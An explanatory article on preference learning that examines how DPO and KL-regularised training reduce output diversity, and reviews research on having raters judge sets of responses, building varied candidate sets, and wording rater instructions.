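# Rating sets of outputs instead of single responses in preference learning

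## What rating single responses can teach, and what only a set can show

Preference learning trains an AI model on judgements about which of its outputs are better. It is a standard late stage in turning a language model into a chatbot. The model writes two responses to the same prompt, a person (or another model standing in for one) picks the better one, and training then makes similar responses more likely. Part of the appeal is that people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an expert answer themselves.

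We can learn a lot about two responses from a choice between them, such as whether each is correct, polite, clear and on topic. Other properties appear only in a set of responses. There is nothing wrong with a model answering 7 when someone asks for a random digit, but there is a problem if a thousand people ask and all of them get 7. In *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) train models directly on comparisons between sets. They give the example of an image generator asked for "a software engineer". Nobody has grounds to prefer a single picture because it shows a man or a woman, but there are good grounds to object to a batch that contains only men.

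Researchers have therefore proposed that raters judge several responses to the same prompt together, as a set, for variety, balance and range of viewpoints. Reading four or eight responses takes longer than reading two, so we should know exactly when ordinary comparisons are not enough. That depends on how ordinary comparisons change a model, and much of this can be derived without experiments.

### From comparisons to a trained model

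The usual recipe, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, lay it out, begins with a model that has already learned to follow instructions by imitating good examples, a stage known as supervised fine-tuning. Developers sample pairs of responses from this model and collect verdicts on them. To turn verdicts into numbers they mostly rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden score r, the reward, and that the chance of a rater preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

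P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

When responses A and B have equal scores, raters pick each half the time. When A's score is higher by 1, they pick A about 73% of the time, and when it is higher by 2, about 88%. Developers then fit a reward model, a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs the score r, to make the raters' observed choices as likely as possible.

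Next comes reinforcement learning. The model in training goes by the name of policy, because it amounts to a probability distribution over responses. It produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts probability towards the high scorers. Left at that, the procedure breaks down: Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, observed that plain reward maximisation turns the language model into a degenerate distribution. The standard remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from a reference model, normally the model as it stood before preference training. Training then maximises

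average reward − β × KL(policy, reference)

Here KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. A large β keeps the policy close to where it started, and a small one lets the reward dominate. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for responses like those it was trained on, and the penalty is supposed to preserve variety by keeping the policy from collapsing onto single high-reward answers.

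Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, is a shortcut that skips the reward model. The penalised objective has a known best solution, and Rafailov and colleagues turned that solution around to express the reward through the policy itself: the reward of a response equals β times the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a comparison of two responses to the same prompt, the extra term cancels. Training can therefore put this implicit reward straight into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjust the policy until it accounts for the raters' verdicts. For a winning response w and a losing response l, the quantity to minimise is

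−log σ( β log[π(w) / π_ref(w)] − β log[π(l) / π_ref(l)] )

where π is the policy, π_ref the reference model, and σ the logistic function, which converts a gap into a probability. Each update makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely, and the updates are largest for pairs that the policy currently has in the wrong order. DPO aims at the same optimum as the longer recipe, so the arithmetic of that optimum applies to both.

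### Equal ratings and nearly equal ones

For any given prompt, the policy that maximises the penalised objective is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp( r(y) / β )

Each response's new probability is its reference probability multiplied by exp(reward / β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. The rescaling cancels when two responses are compared, so the odds of A against B are the reference odds times exp(reward gap / β).

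Suppose the prompt is to pick a random digit, the raters rightly consider all ten digits equally good, and the reference model outputs 7 in 60% of cases. The reward gap between any two digits is zero, and exp(0) is 1, so the trained policy also outputs 7 in 60% of cases. Better raters and more data would not change this. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, traced much of the loss of variety in trained models to this formula. On their page for the 2026 conference version, they point out that lowering β does not help rare answers catch up with common ones that have the same reward.

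A nearly even split among raters can produce a lopsided policy. Suppose answers A and B are equally common in the reference model, and A's reward is higher by 0.1. Under Bradley–Terry, that gap means raters chose A 52.5% of the time. With β at 0.05, a value *LiPO* (Liu, Qin et al., 2024) used in its experiments, the odds of A grow by a factor of exp(0.1 / 0.05), or about 7.4, which turns a 50–50 split between the answers into 88–12. At a β of 0.01, the same gap multiplies the odds by about 22,000, and the model almost never produces B.

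Whether this amplification is a fault depends on the question. If A is right and B is wrong, developers want it. But if the raters split because they want different things, training has turned a bare majority into near unanimity.

These calculations describe the best policy the objective allows, but actual training can produce a less varied one. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards that only separate valid outputs from invalid ones. A real network may be unable to represent the ideal policy exactly. The paper predicts qualitatively that, with a small β, a policy that puts nearly all its probability on one valid output can then score better on the objective than the more varied policies the network can represent, and that optimisation tends to drift towards fewer valid outputs. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026)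 attributes the pressure towards collapse to the expected-reward objective itself, which the KL penalty only counteracts. If either account is right, a model that keeps its old proportions under equal ratings is the optimistic case, and the penalty protects variety only where developers have tuned it carefully.

### How much variety training removes

Picking random numbers is a convenient first test because everyone agrees on the right distribution. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) reports that most models used only two or three of the values when asked for a number from 1 to 10. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) gives an example in which Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct picked a number between 1 and 100 four times and chose 53 every time.

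Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, removed the sampling noise by computing each number's probability directly from the model, and compared 15 open models before and after instruction tuning. All 15 became less uniform. For numbers from 1 to 30, 13.5% of the probability in Google's base gemma-3-4b would have to move to make the distribution uniform. After tuning, the figure was 96.6%, about the maximum possible for thirty numbers, and the model outputs 17 essentially every time. The base version gave 17 slightly less than an equal share of probability, so tuning introduced this preference rather than preserving it. The number that tuning favored varied between models, and the base models' probabilities did not predict which it would be. The results were more consistent for 1 to 10, where 7 was the most probable number in 28 of 33 tuned conditions. Because the comparison treats everything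 between the base model and the released chat model as one step, it does not show how much of the effect comes from preference ratings.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) examined each post-training stage separately, using Olmo 3, a family of models that comes with a saved copy from every stage. They sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how far apart the responses were in meaning. The numbers below show variety as a percentage of the base model's.

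| Olmo 3 line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | none | none | single stage | 93% |

The Think line lost most of its variety by imitating reasoning traces from two teacher models, before any training on preference data. A better way of collecting preferences could not have prevented that loss, but it might have reversed some of it, since supervised training on data from more sources restored a median 40% of the lost variety in the Instruct line, which starts from the already narrowed Think model. DPO itself was a serious cause of lost variety in the Instruct line.

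Some of the narrowing also comes from models making fewer mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues checked this on tasks with verifiable answers by measuring variety among only the correct responses. Genuine narrowing accounted for 38% of the drop on MBPP, a programming benchmark, and 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys formatting instructions. Error removal is a less plausible explanation on contested topics, where the losses were among the steepest. On PRISM, a collection of value-laden prompts, the Think model lost 78% of its variety.

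Using a larger model does not solve the problem. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) had models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters write stories beginning "Once upon a time", then had another model label features such as each story's location, genre and main character. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, but among instruction-tuned versions of the same models, the larger ones generally wrote less varied stories. Springer and colleagues suggest that this is because larger models fit their tuning data more closely, and that data is narrow. In their own training runs, variety fell as they used more tuning examples.

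*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tested whether users can still get a different answer by asking for it after a model has been trained towards a narrow default. The researchers took questions about everyday decisions with two defensible answers, one for each end of a cultural value such as individualism against collectivism, and trained models towards one end only. Under supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. More training also made them harder to steer to the other side by explicit instruction, as did a weaker penalty for leaving the reference model under DPO and reinforcement learning. Steering mostly failed because the models could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view. In a small share of cases, they could identify it but still did not give it. Fine-tuning the models only to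 recognise the matching answer restored much of the lost steerability. The training was deliberately one-sided, and Dierking and colleagues do not present it as representative of commercial models, so the size of the effect may not carry over. The results still weaken the argument that a narrow default does little harm because users can ask for something else.

### A test for needing a set

A better score for single responses might still make rating sets unnecessary. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training reasoning models, gives a precise condition for this. A score for sets of responses, all sampled from the policy, is unnecessary if some score for single responses, fixed in advance, has the same expected value under every possible policy. Rating single responses would then train the same thing. If no such score exists, the objective is about sets.

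Ratings of single responses are enough to estimate average quality. If a rater reads four responses and reports their mean quality, the expected value of that report is the expected quality of one response. Showing a rater several responses together is therefore not enough to make the rating a judgement of the set as a whole.

Suppose a prompt has exactly two good answers, A and B, each worth a reward of 1, and a policy gives A with probability p and B otherwise. The expected single-response reward is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 1, which is 1 for any p, so a model that always says A scores the same as one that alternates between A and B. Now suppose four sampled responses are scored together, with a reward of 1 if they include both answers and 0 if they don't. The expected reward is then 1 − p⁴ − (1 − p)⁴, because the set fails only when all four responses are A or all four are B. This is 0.875 when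 p is 0.5 and about 0.34 when p is 0.9.

No fixed score for single responses can reproduce those numbers. If a model answers A with probability p and B otherwise, its expected score is p times the score of A plus (1 − p) times the score of B, which is a straight line in p. A model that always answers A or always answers B never gives both answers, so the line would have to be zero at both ends. It would then be zero everywhere, but the true value at p = 1/2 is 0.875.

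There is an apparent way round this. Orney and colleagues note that one can always define the worth of a response as the expected score of a set that contains it, and then average that worth over responses. For the two-answer example it looks like this:

| Share of A | Single-response reward | Chance that four samples contain both | Worth of an A | Worth of a B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
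| 0.9 | 1 | 0.344 | 0.271 | 0.999 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.039 | 0.030 | 1.000 |

The averages come out right, but the worth of a B depends on how often the model outputs B. When the model outputs A 90% of the time, a B is worth almost four times as much as an A, and at 50% they are worth the same. A rater who reads B on its own cannot tell which row applies, and the row changes during training, so a score that depends on the policy does not count for the test.

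A sceptic can fairly object that developers can get variety without expressing a preference for it. GX-Chen and colleagues propose a method that uses only single-response scores. It raises the reward for good answers that the reference model rarely gives, by just enough to cancel their disadvantage in the formula. In the digit example, if the nine other digits share the remaining 40% equally and β is 0.05, adding about 0.13 to each one's reward makes the optimal policy almost exactly uniform. In their experiments, the method improved both quality and diversity for language models and for models that design molecules.

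So where good answers are easy to identify, a developer may not need to rate sets. But the bonus comes from the reference model's probabilities, and raters comparing a 3 with a 7 would not have supplied it. It also evens out the probabilities of individual responses, not of kinds of response. If one viewpoint has a hundred good phrasings for every phrasing of another, giving every good phrasing equal probability leaves the first viewpoint a hundred times as common. Someone still has to decide which responses amount to the same thing, which requires looking at more than one of them.

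A set objective does not necessarily reward variety, so anyone who wants variety has to include it in the score. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct, counts as a set objective because no fixed single-response score reproduces it. But on any one prompt, a model that gives the same correct answer every time gets full marks.

### Long lists and large piles

Several methods handle more than two responses at a time, and some have "list" or "set" in their titles. They are easy to confuse with set rating, but most of them still grade responses one by one.

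Ranking is the oldest of these ideas. Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, train a model on an ordered list of responses. Training raises the probability of the best response relative to all the others, sets it aside, then does the same for the next best, and so on down the list. Liu and colleagues put this and other methods into one framework, where each response in the list has its own label between 0 and 1 and DPO is the case of a list with two items. With lists, a rater reads the prompt once and provides several comparisons. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, their preferred method kept improving as lists grew longer.

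A ranking does not record redundancy. In those experiments, a reward model compared every pair among eight responses, and each response's label was its average chance of winning. A near-copy of the best response wins about as often as the original, so it gets about the same label. Four versions of the same good idea can therefore take the top four places with no penalty for repetition.

Other methods contrast a group of good responses with a group of bad ones. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, extend Bradley–Terry so that the good group's probability of winning is the sum of its members' strengths divided by the sum of all the responses' strengths. If three good responses have strength 2 each and three bad ones have strength 1 each, the good group wins with probability 6/9, whether the good responses are three different ideas or one idea in three wordings.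 When scores are available, the method sorts responses into the two groups by whether each one scores above the average for its prompt, so the sorting also treats each response individually. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in the similarly named *MPPO*, compare the single best response with any number of worse ones. Their data had four responses per instruction, each with its own score out of ten from GPT-4.

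These methods extract more from the same ratings, which improves results on standard quality benchmarks. Xie and colleagues beat DPO on both benchmarks they used. The methods are probably worth trying before anything more elaborate if the problem is wasted data, but they don't help with a model that always gives the same answer.

When raters judge a set as a whole, swapping one good response for another equally good one can change their verdict. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two sets of five suggestions for improving urban transport. One set includes more frequent buses and trains, bike sharing, car-free zones and better routes for pedestrians. The other is mostly technological and management fixes, such as smart parking meters and dynamic tolls. Every suggestion in both sets is sensible, and a rater scoring them one at a time might well give them all the same score. The preference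 for the broader set appears only when the rater sees all five suggestions together.

### One response that lays out several views

For some prompts, one response can cover a range of views. If a user asks whether a city should ban cars from its centre, a model can present the arguments of shopkeepers, residents and commuters in a single answer. Raters can then reward breadth by comparing single responses, without having to read sets. When the user wants an overview of a contested question, such an answer may well be better than a set of separate ones.

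Presenting several views in one response does not work when the output has to be a single thing, such as a random digit, a picture of an engineer or a short story. It also serves users badly when they want a recommendation or the strongest version of one position. Overviews can also become uniform. If every overview of the car ban presents the same three positions, people who hold a fourth are never represented, and raters can see that the overviews are all alike only by comparing many responses.

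Some evidence also suggests that asking for varied outputs in a single context falls short, even where the format permits it. Springer and colleagues asked instruction-tuned models to write several stories in one context and to make them differ. The stories were more varied than those from separate requests, but still much less varied than the base models' output.

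## Assembling the sets to be judged

Raters can only choose among the responses they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If the model almost always writes secular replies, raters usually compare one secular reply with another, and those choices carry no information about who would prefer a religious one, however many people take part. Rating whole sets doesn't solve this problem, because a rater can prefer the more varied of two secular sets but can't reward a kind of reply that is missing from both.

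### Waiting for variety to turn up

The simplest way to build a set is independent sampling, which means running the same prompt several times and collecting the results. Most preference datasets use it, and it works if the model produces each kind of response reasonably often. It failed in *PopAlign* (Li, Singh and Grover, 2024), where the goal was to build gender-balanced sets of pictures for training SDXL, an image generator. Only 6 of the 100 pictures SDXL made for the prompt "doctor" showed women, and none of the 100 for "engineer" did.

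At a rate of 6%, the chance that six independent pictures include exactly three women is 20 × 0.06³ × 0.94³, where 20 is the number of ways to choose which three pictures show women. That is 0.36%, or about one set in 279, so a developer would have to generate nearly 1,700 pictures to expect a single balanced set. About 69% of the sets would contain no women. For engineers the true rate is unknown, but about 3% is the highest rate consistent with seeing no women in 100 pictures. Even at that rate, only about one set in 2,000 would be balanced.

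Zhang and colleagues tried several temperatures and found no steady relationship between the range of values in a model's text responses and its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks each next word. Raising the temperature may therefore not broaden the values in a set, because a model can word the same advice in many ways.

### What people choose and what models write

To measure how much raters might be missing, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people through the polling company YouGov, with nationally representative samples of 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for productivity tips, a wedding toast or help with talking to one's mother. Each participant saw 20 of the prompts in a local language and picked a favourite from four short responses to each. Three responses were hand-picked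 to represent the two ends of a scale of values and a balanced middle. The fourth was the ordinary answer from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

Most of the prompts used one of two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values (religion, family ties, respect for authority) to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy. Each choice counted as 0, 0.5 or 1, and a person's score on a scale was the average of these numbers.

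The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts, and used GPT-4o to judge where each answer fell relative to the balanced one. People in every country were spread widely over both scales, but the models, answering in English, almost all landed in the secular-rational and self-expression corner. People differed mostly within countries rather than between them, so a developer who built one set of responses per country would still miss most of the variation.

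The study's headline result is that the models' answers match only 41% of human preference scores. Zhang and colleagues calculated this by taking the lowest model score on each scale and counting the people who scored at least that high on both. The figure therefore describes an overlap between averages and doesn't mean people would reject 59% of the answers they get.

It also leaves out every case in which a participant picked the ordinary Llama answer. Participants did so 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with the 25% expected from random picks. Zhang and colleagues excluded these cases because the ordinary answer usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, which gave those values two of the four options. When these cases are included, people's scores shift towards self-expression, though a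 significant number in each country stay on the survival side. The survey is strong evidence that people differ more than models do, but weaker evidence that the ordinary answers serve most people badly. The popularity of those answers suggests that deliberately adding variety can introduce responses that fewer people like.

### Asking one model for several different answers

On the same prompts, Zhang and colleagues checked coverage in sets of four independent samples. Averaged across models, only 15% of sets contained a response with traditional values, and 30% contained one with survival values. They then asked each model to write all four responses in one go, using the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." Coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values, although the instruction did not mention either scale.

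In negatively correlated sampling, once a set contains one kind of response, another of the same kind becomes less likely. Independent samples can't have this property, because the model writes each one without access to the others. When it writes four in a row, the earlier ones are in its context, so it can avoid repeating them. For the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", four independent answers from GPT-4o all began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When asked for four different answers, it offered a friendly chat, a talk through the task, a push to start with five minutes of work, and a defence of slowing down.

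To estimate roughly how much sampling this saves, we can assume that every prompt has the same chance of getting a traditional response. Coverage of 15% in sets of four would then mean a chance of about 4% per response, and reaching 60% coverage would take 23 independent samples per prompt. For survival values, raising coverage from 30% to 53% would take nine samples. The real numbers are probably higher, since a model may almost never give such an answer to some prompts.

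The method still left 40% of sets without a traditional response, a shortfall in line with Springer and colleagues' story experiment.

### Sampling from many models

Another way to widen a set is to take its members from different models. In PRISM, the collection of value-laden prompts mentioned earlier, the 1,500 participants began each conversation by comparing about four responses from a pool of 21 models.

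This only helps if the models differ in ways that matter to raters. The survey gives one reason to doubt that they do, since 21 models gave answers with similar values. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) gives another, reporting that models repeat themselves on open-ended prompts and also resemble one another. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes the strength of that second piece of evidence, because 20% to 32% of response pairs with different ideas still exceed the similarity threshold the original paper used to identify convergence. Ordinary pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so the criticism doesn't explain the whole effect. The 2026 paper also found that prompting reliably raises measured diversity, which fits with the results from asking one model for differing answers.

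Zhang and colleagues compared the approaches by training models on each. They took about 6,000 opening prompts from PRISM and built three datasets with candidate responses from different sources. The first used independent samples from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the second used PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and the third used four differing responses that Llama wrote together. GPT-4o simulated a rater who always favours one end of one scale, and picked a winner from each set. The researchers trained two Llama models on these choices, and the same judge compared each trained model with its original version. A win rate of 50% means the judge preferred the trained model no more often than the original. The table gives the win rates after supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, with the 8-billion-parameter Llama first and the 70-billion one second.

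| Value the rater favoured | One model, independent | 21 models, independent | One model, differing answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% / 51% | 53% / 52% | 70% / 64% |
| Traditional | 49% / 50% | 56% / 53% | 81% / 82% |
| Self-expression | 68% / 59% | 63% / 62% | 96% / 87% |
| Survival | 51% / 58% | 62% / 60% | 81% / 85% |

Using 21 models helped a little with traditional and survival values, but far less than asking one model for differing answers. The likely reason is that when all the candidates express the same values, the judge rates them equally, the procedure picks a winner at random, and the choice provides no useful training signal.

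Results were less consistent with other methods. Supervised fine-tuning alone reached only 55–57% for secular-rational values. When the researchers skipped training and showed the smaller Llama ten examples of survival-minded choices, it won 43% of the time with the differing answers and 49% with those from 21 models. The same simulated rater did both the labelling and the grading. This is fair for comparing the three sources of candidates, since the rater's errors affect all of them, but human raters might not produce gains of the same size. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they showed the benefit only for these two scales.

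Mixing models can also teach a reward model to favour the style of particular models. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained small reward models on PRISM and looked for features that predicted which comparisons the reward models got right. One of the strongest was which model wrote each response. The reward models had apparently learned the style of the better-liked models and scored unseen responses accordingly. That shortcut isn't available when one model writes the whole set. On Community Alignment, a dataset built that way, Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models instead memorised traits of raters from a second round of recruitment.

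### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues built that dataset based on the results of their experiments. It has 233,319 comparisons, 66% of them in languages other than English, from 3,603 paid raters in the same five countries. In the first turn of a conversation, raters saw three differing responses from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and its ordinary response. In later turns, they saw four differing responses.

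The raters chose the one response they preferred out of four. These choices suit DPO and other ordinary methods, but nobody judged whether the four made a good collection or compared one set with another. The closest thing to a judgement of a set comes from the 2,582 prompts that at least ten people annotated. If every option attracts some annotators, the set probably covers real differences in taste, and if they all pick the same option, the other three added little.

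The dataset has other limits. All raters needed some English to read the instructions, and they were more educated than the general population. People over 55 had trouble with the software, and 69% of the Indian raters were men. Zhang and colleagues therefore also provide a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, though not by education. They told the model that wrote the prepared prompts to avoid subjects including politics, health and human rights, so the contested questions where viewpoints matter most have to come from prompts the raters wrote. One model also wrote all the candidate responses, so a viewpoint it handles badly will be missing or poorly expressed throughout the dataset.

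### Adding attributes to the prompt

Balanced sets of engineers would not turn up by chance, so Li and colleagues took 300 neutral prompts, such as one for a botanist cataloguing plants in a forest, and added words for two genders and six racial categories. Pictures from the expanded prompts made up the winning set, and pictures from the neutral prompt made up the losing set. A face detector and a classifier removed unclear cases, such as astronauts in helmets. During training, both sets had the neutral prompt as their caption, so the model learned to vary people's gender and race even when the prompt specified neither.

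No rater compared these sets, because the way they were built determined in advance which one would be labeled as better. This saves the cost of paying raters, and it is reasonable where everyone agrees on the goal. But the labels reflect the designer's preference, and if the extra words also change the lighting or the clothes, training rewards those changes too.

The list of attributes also determines what counts as variety. A set of doctors balanced across two genders and six racial categories can still contain only slim thirty-year-olds. Li and colleagues warn that non-binary people and ethnicities outside the list could be absent from the data. They also avoided prompts such as "the president of the United States in the 1800s", for which a balanced set would be historically inaccurate.

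Designers can check their list of values for gaps before building the sets. Before their main survey, Zhang and colleagues ran a smaller study with about 200 people per country, who could write the responses they would have liked to see. The researchers then checked these responses for values they had not thought of. Asking a model for "diverse values" avoids the need for a written list, but the model's own tendencies then determine which values appear.

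### Swapping one member at a time

Li and colleagues also proposed a way to build sets without a fixed list of attributes. A person starts with a set of generated pictures. The procedure replaces a random picture with a new one, and the person accepts the change if it makes the set fairer and otherwise restores the old picture. This repeats until the person considers the set balanced. If the set is mostly men, for example, the person would accept a woman in place of a man but not the reverse. Because the person never has to name the relevant attributes beforehand, the procedure could handle cases that the classifier can't, such as non-binary people or same-sex couples.

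They did not run it because finding qualified people to build a large collection this way would have cost too much. Suppose a set of doctors starts with six men and each new picture has a 6% chance of showing a woman. The first woman takes about 17 proposals on average. The second takes 20, because one proposal in six would now replace the woman already there, and the third takes 25. One balanced set of six therefore takes about 62 decisions. That is far fewer than the 1,700 pictures needed to get a balanced set by chance, but it is still a lot of work for one training example. If the model never draws a female engineer, the procedure never finishes for engineers. Drawing the new pictures from expanded prompts would speed it up but bring back the list.

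### Choosing from a larger pool

Generating responses costs less than paying people to read them, so a developer can also generate many and show raters only a few. In *AMPO*, Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2025) drew 32 responses per prompt from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and scored them all with a reward model. They kept the highest-scoring response as the good example. For the bad examples, one version of their method clustered the responses by meaning and took the lowest-scoring one from each cluster.

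On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, the resulting model won 52.4% of comparisons after a correction for length. Taking the lowest-scoring responses gave 50.8%, and using only the best and worst gave 47.6%. On the harder Arena-Hard benchmark, the three methods scored 39.4%, 35.3% and 34.6%. Covering different kinds of bad answer therefore helps, but the method uses only one good example per prompt, so it doesn't train the model to vary its good answers.

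AMPO also doesn't reduce the number of human labels needed, since it scores all 32 responses before choosing. But the clustering needs no scores, so a developer could cluster 32 responses into four groups and show raters one response from each. If 4% of responses express traditional values, about 73% of pools of 32 would contain at least one that does. Whether raters see one depends on the clustering, which may separate responses by topic or wording when the developer cares about viewpoint.

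Other methods do choose responses before anyone annotates them, but they look for informative pairs rather than varied sets. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) generate responses from 30 models, predict the quality of each, and send two with a large predicted gap to a language model to judge. Their method matched or beat earlier ones with as little as a sixth of the annotated data. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues that near-ties are a better choice because they are the most ambiguous pairs and so the most informative to ask about. Neither rule suits a set meant to show variety, because a large gap tends to pair a good answer with a bad one, and the two responses in a near-tie can easily express the same idea.

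### How many responses to include

Raters for preference datasets usually see at most four responses at once, and Li and colleagues used sets of five when they asked people to compare image models. Small sets are quicker to read, but their contents depend heavily on chance. The table shows this for pictures sampled independently from a model that draws women 6% of the time and from one that draws women and men equally often.

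| Pictures in set | Exactly half women, 6% model | Exactly half women, even model | All one gender, even model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.3% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 1.9% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| 6 | 0.36% | 31.3% | 3.1% |
| 8 | 0.07% | 27.3% | 0.8% |

If a model is equally likely to draw a woman or a man, a set of four pictures will show only women or only men one time in eight. This happens less often in larger sets, but so does exact balance. A rater who insisted on three women in six pictures would mark down this model more than two thirds of the time. It makes more sense to ask raters whether a set is badly lopsided.

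A set needs more outputs to cover more categories. Two genders and six racial categories make twelve combinations, and a model that drew all twelve equally often would need about 37 pictures on average to show each at least once. A question with three main positions needs fewer responses, but even a model that took each position equally often would show all three in only 44% of sets of four.

A model that writes several answers together can avoid repeating itself, so four answers may be enough to show raters the main options. But such a set doesn't show what a thousand users would get if each asked separately. To judge that, raters need independently sampled answers, including any repeats.

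## Asking people to judge sets

The obvious question to ask raters is "Which set is better?", but other questions can produce the opposite verdict on the same two sets.

Suppose raters see two sets of four answers to the question of whether a city should ban cars from its centre. The answers in the first set are all well written, but three support a ban and only one opposes it. The answers in the second set take four different positions, but one is muddled. Raters asked which set is more diverse should choose the second, while raters asked which set is better could reasonably choose either.

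| Question | What the answer measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Which set is better? | Overall preference | Whether quality or variety decided it |
| Which set is more diverse? | Relative variety | Quality, and the size of the difference |
| How diverse is this set, from 1 to 5? | Variety on the rater's own scale | A shared standard between raters |
| How many kinds does it contain? | Range | The balance between the kinds |

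Counting the kinds of output in a set does not show how balanced the set is. Eight pictures of engineers include two genders whether they show four women and four men or one woman and seven men. When balance matters, raters also have to count the outputs of each kind.

People who study search engines have compared whole pages of results this way for years. In *Which Diversity Evaluation Measures Are Good?* (2019), Sakai and Zeng used 33,810 verdicts from 15 assessors, who each judged 1,127 pairs of result pages twice, once for relevance and once for diversity. The diversity question was which page would probably satisfy more users. It tests for useful variety, since a page of varied but irrelevant links satisfies nobody. The same question would suit sets of viewpoints too, but raters would have to guess what people unlike themselves want.

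### Separating variety from quality

An overall verdict can hide a difference between two models. *ImageReFL* (Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of training image generators on a reward model, one designed to preserve more variety. Twenty people looked at two rows of images for the same caption and said which row was more diverse, which matched the caption better and which was more appealing. They could answer "no preference" to each question.

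In one of the four setups, the method designed for variety won 74.0% on diversity but only 45.9% on appeal. A single overall question would probably have given a result in between, depending on how much each rater cared about variety. If that result had been close to 50%, the two methods would have looked equally good. In the other three setups, the same method won on all three questions, so an overall verdict would have correctly favoured it without showing why.

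A reward model fitted to overall verdicts learns whatever trade-off the raters made on average. If raters give separate verdicts instead, the developer can choose the trade-off openly and change it later without paying for new ratings.

Separate questions don't fully solve the problem, because poor quality also lowers people's ratings of diversity. Tevet and Berant noticed this in a pilot for *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020), where graduate students gave low diversity ratings to sets that were varied but badly written. In the main experiments, workers therefore rated the quality of one response first, and then read an instruction to ignore quality when judging diversity. They also had to write their own response before seeing the question, to make sure they had read the prompt.

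*A Universal Avoidance Method for Diverse Multi-branch Generation* (Park, Jhang and Jung, 2026) reports a more extreme case. Five students rated sets of five stories from 1 to 5 on separate questions about diversity, fluency, creativity and coherence. One baseline produced almost entirely broken text. Its outputs had hardly any wording in common, and a language model scored their diversity at 0.93 out of 1, but the students gave them 1.0 out of 5, the lowest possible score. The students' score is defensible, because they were asked whether the stories were fundamentally different, and nonsense hardly counts as a story. But it means that a low diversity rating can reflect either repetition or bad writing.

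### Telling raters what kind of variety counts

Even apart from quality, "diverse" is ambiguous. It could describe eight red flowers of different species or eight roses of different colours. In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) tested how much this ambiguity matters by showing raters sets with predetermined right answers.

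They chose ten pairs of a concept and an aspect that could vary, such as flowers and colour, chairs and material, or animals and background. For each pair, they generated three sets of eight images. With flowers, the sets were:

- roses in eight colours
- eight kinds of flower, all red
- eight kinds of flower, each in a different colour

If colour is what counts, the first and third sets are equally diverse, and both beat the second. (The paper at one point describes the second and third as equal, but this contradicts its previous sentence and looks like a slip.)

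Raters compared two sets side by side under three versions of the instructions. In the first, they saw only the concept. In the second, the question named the aspect. In the third, they also had to count the distinct values of that aspect in each set before giving a verdict. The table shows how often their verdicts matched the answer key.

| Instructions | 4 images per set | 8 images per set |
|---|---|---|
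| Aspect not named | 30.0% | 26.7% |
| Aspect named | 82.5% | 53.3% |
| Aspect named, count first | – | 77.9% |

Raters chose from four answers: left more diverse, right more diverse, equally diverse, or unable to answer. Random clicking would be right 25% of the time, or 33% if nobody used the last option. So when no aspect was named, the raters did no better than chance.

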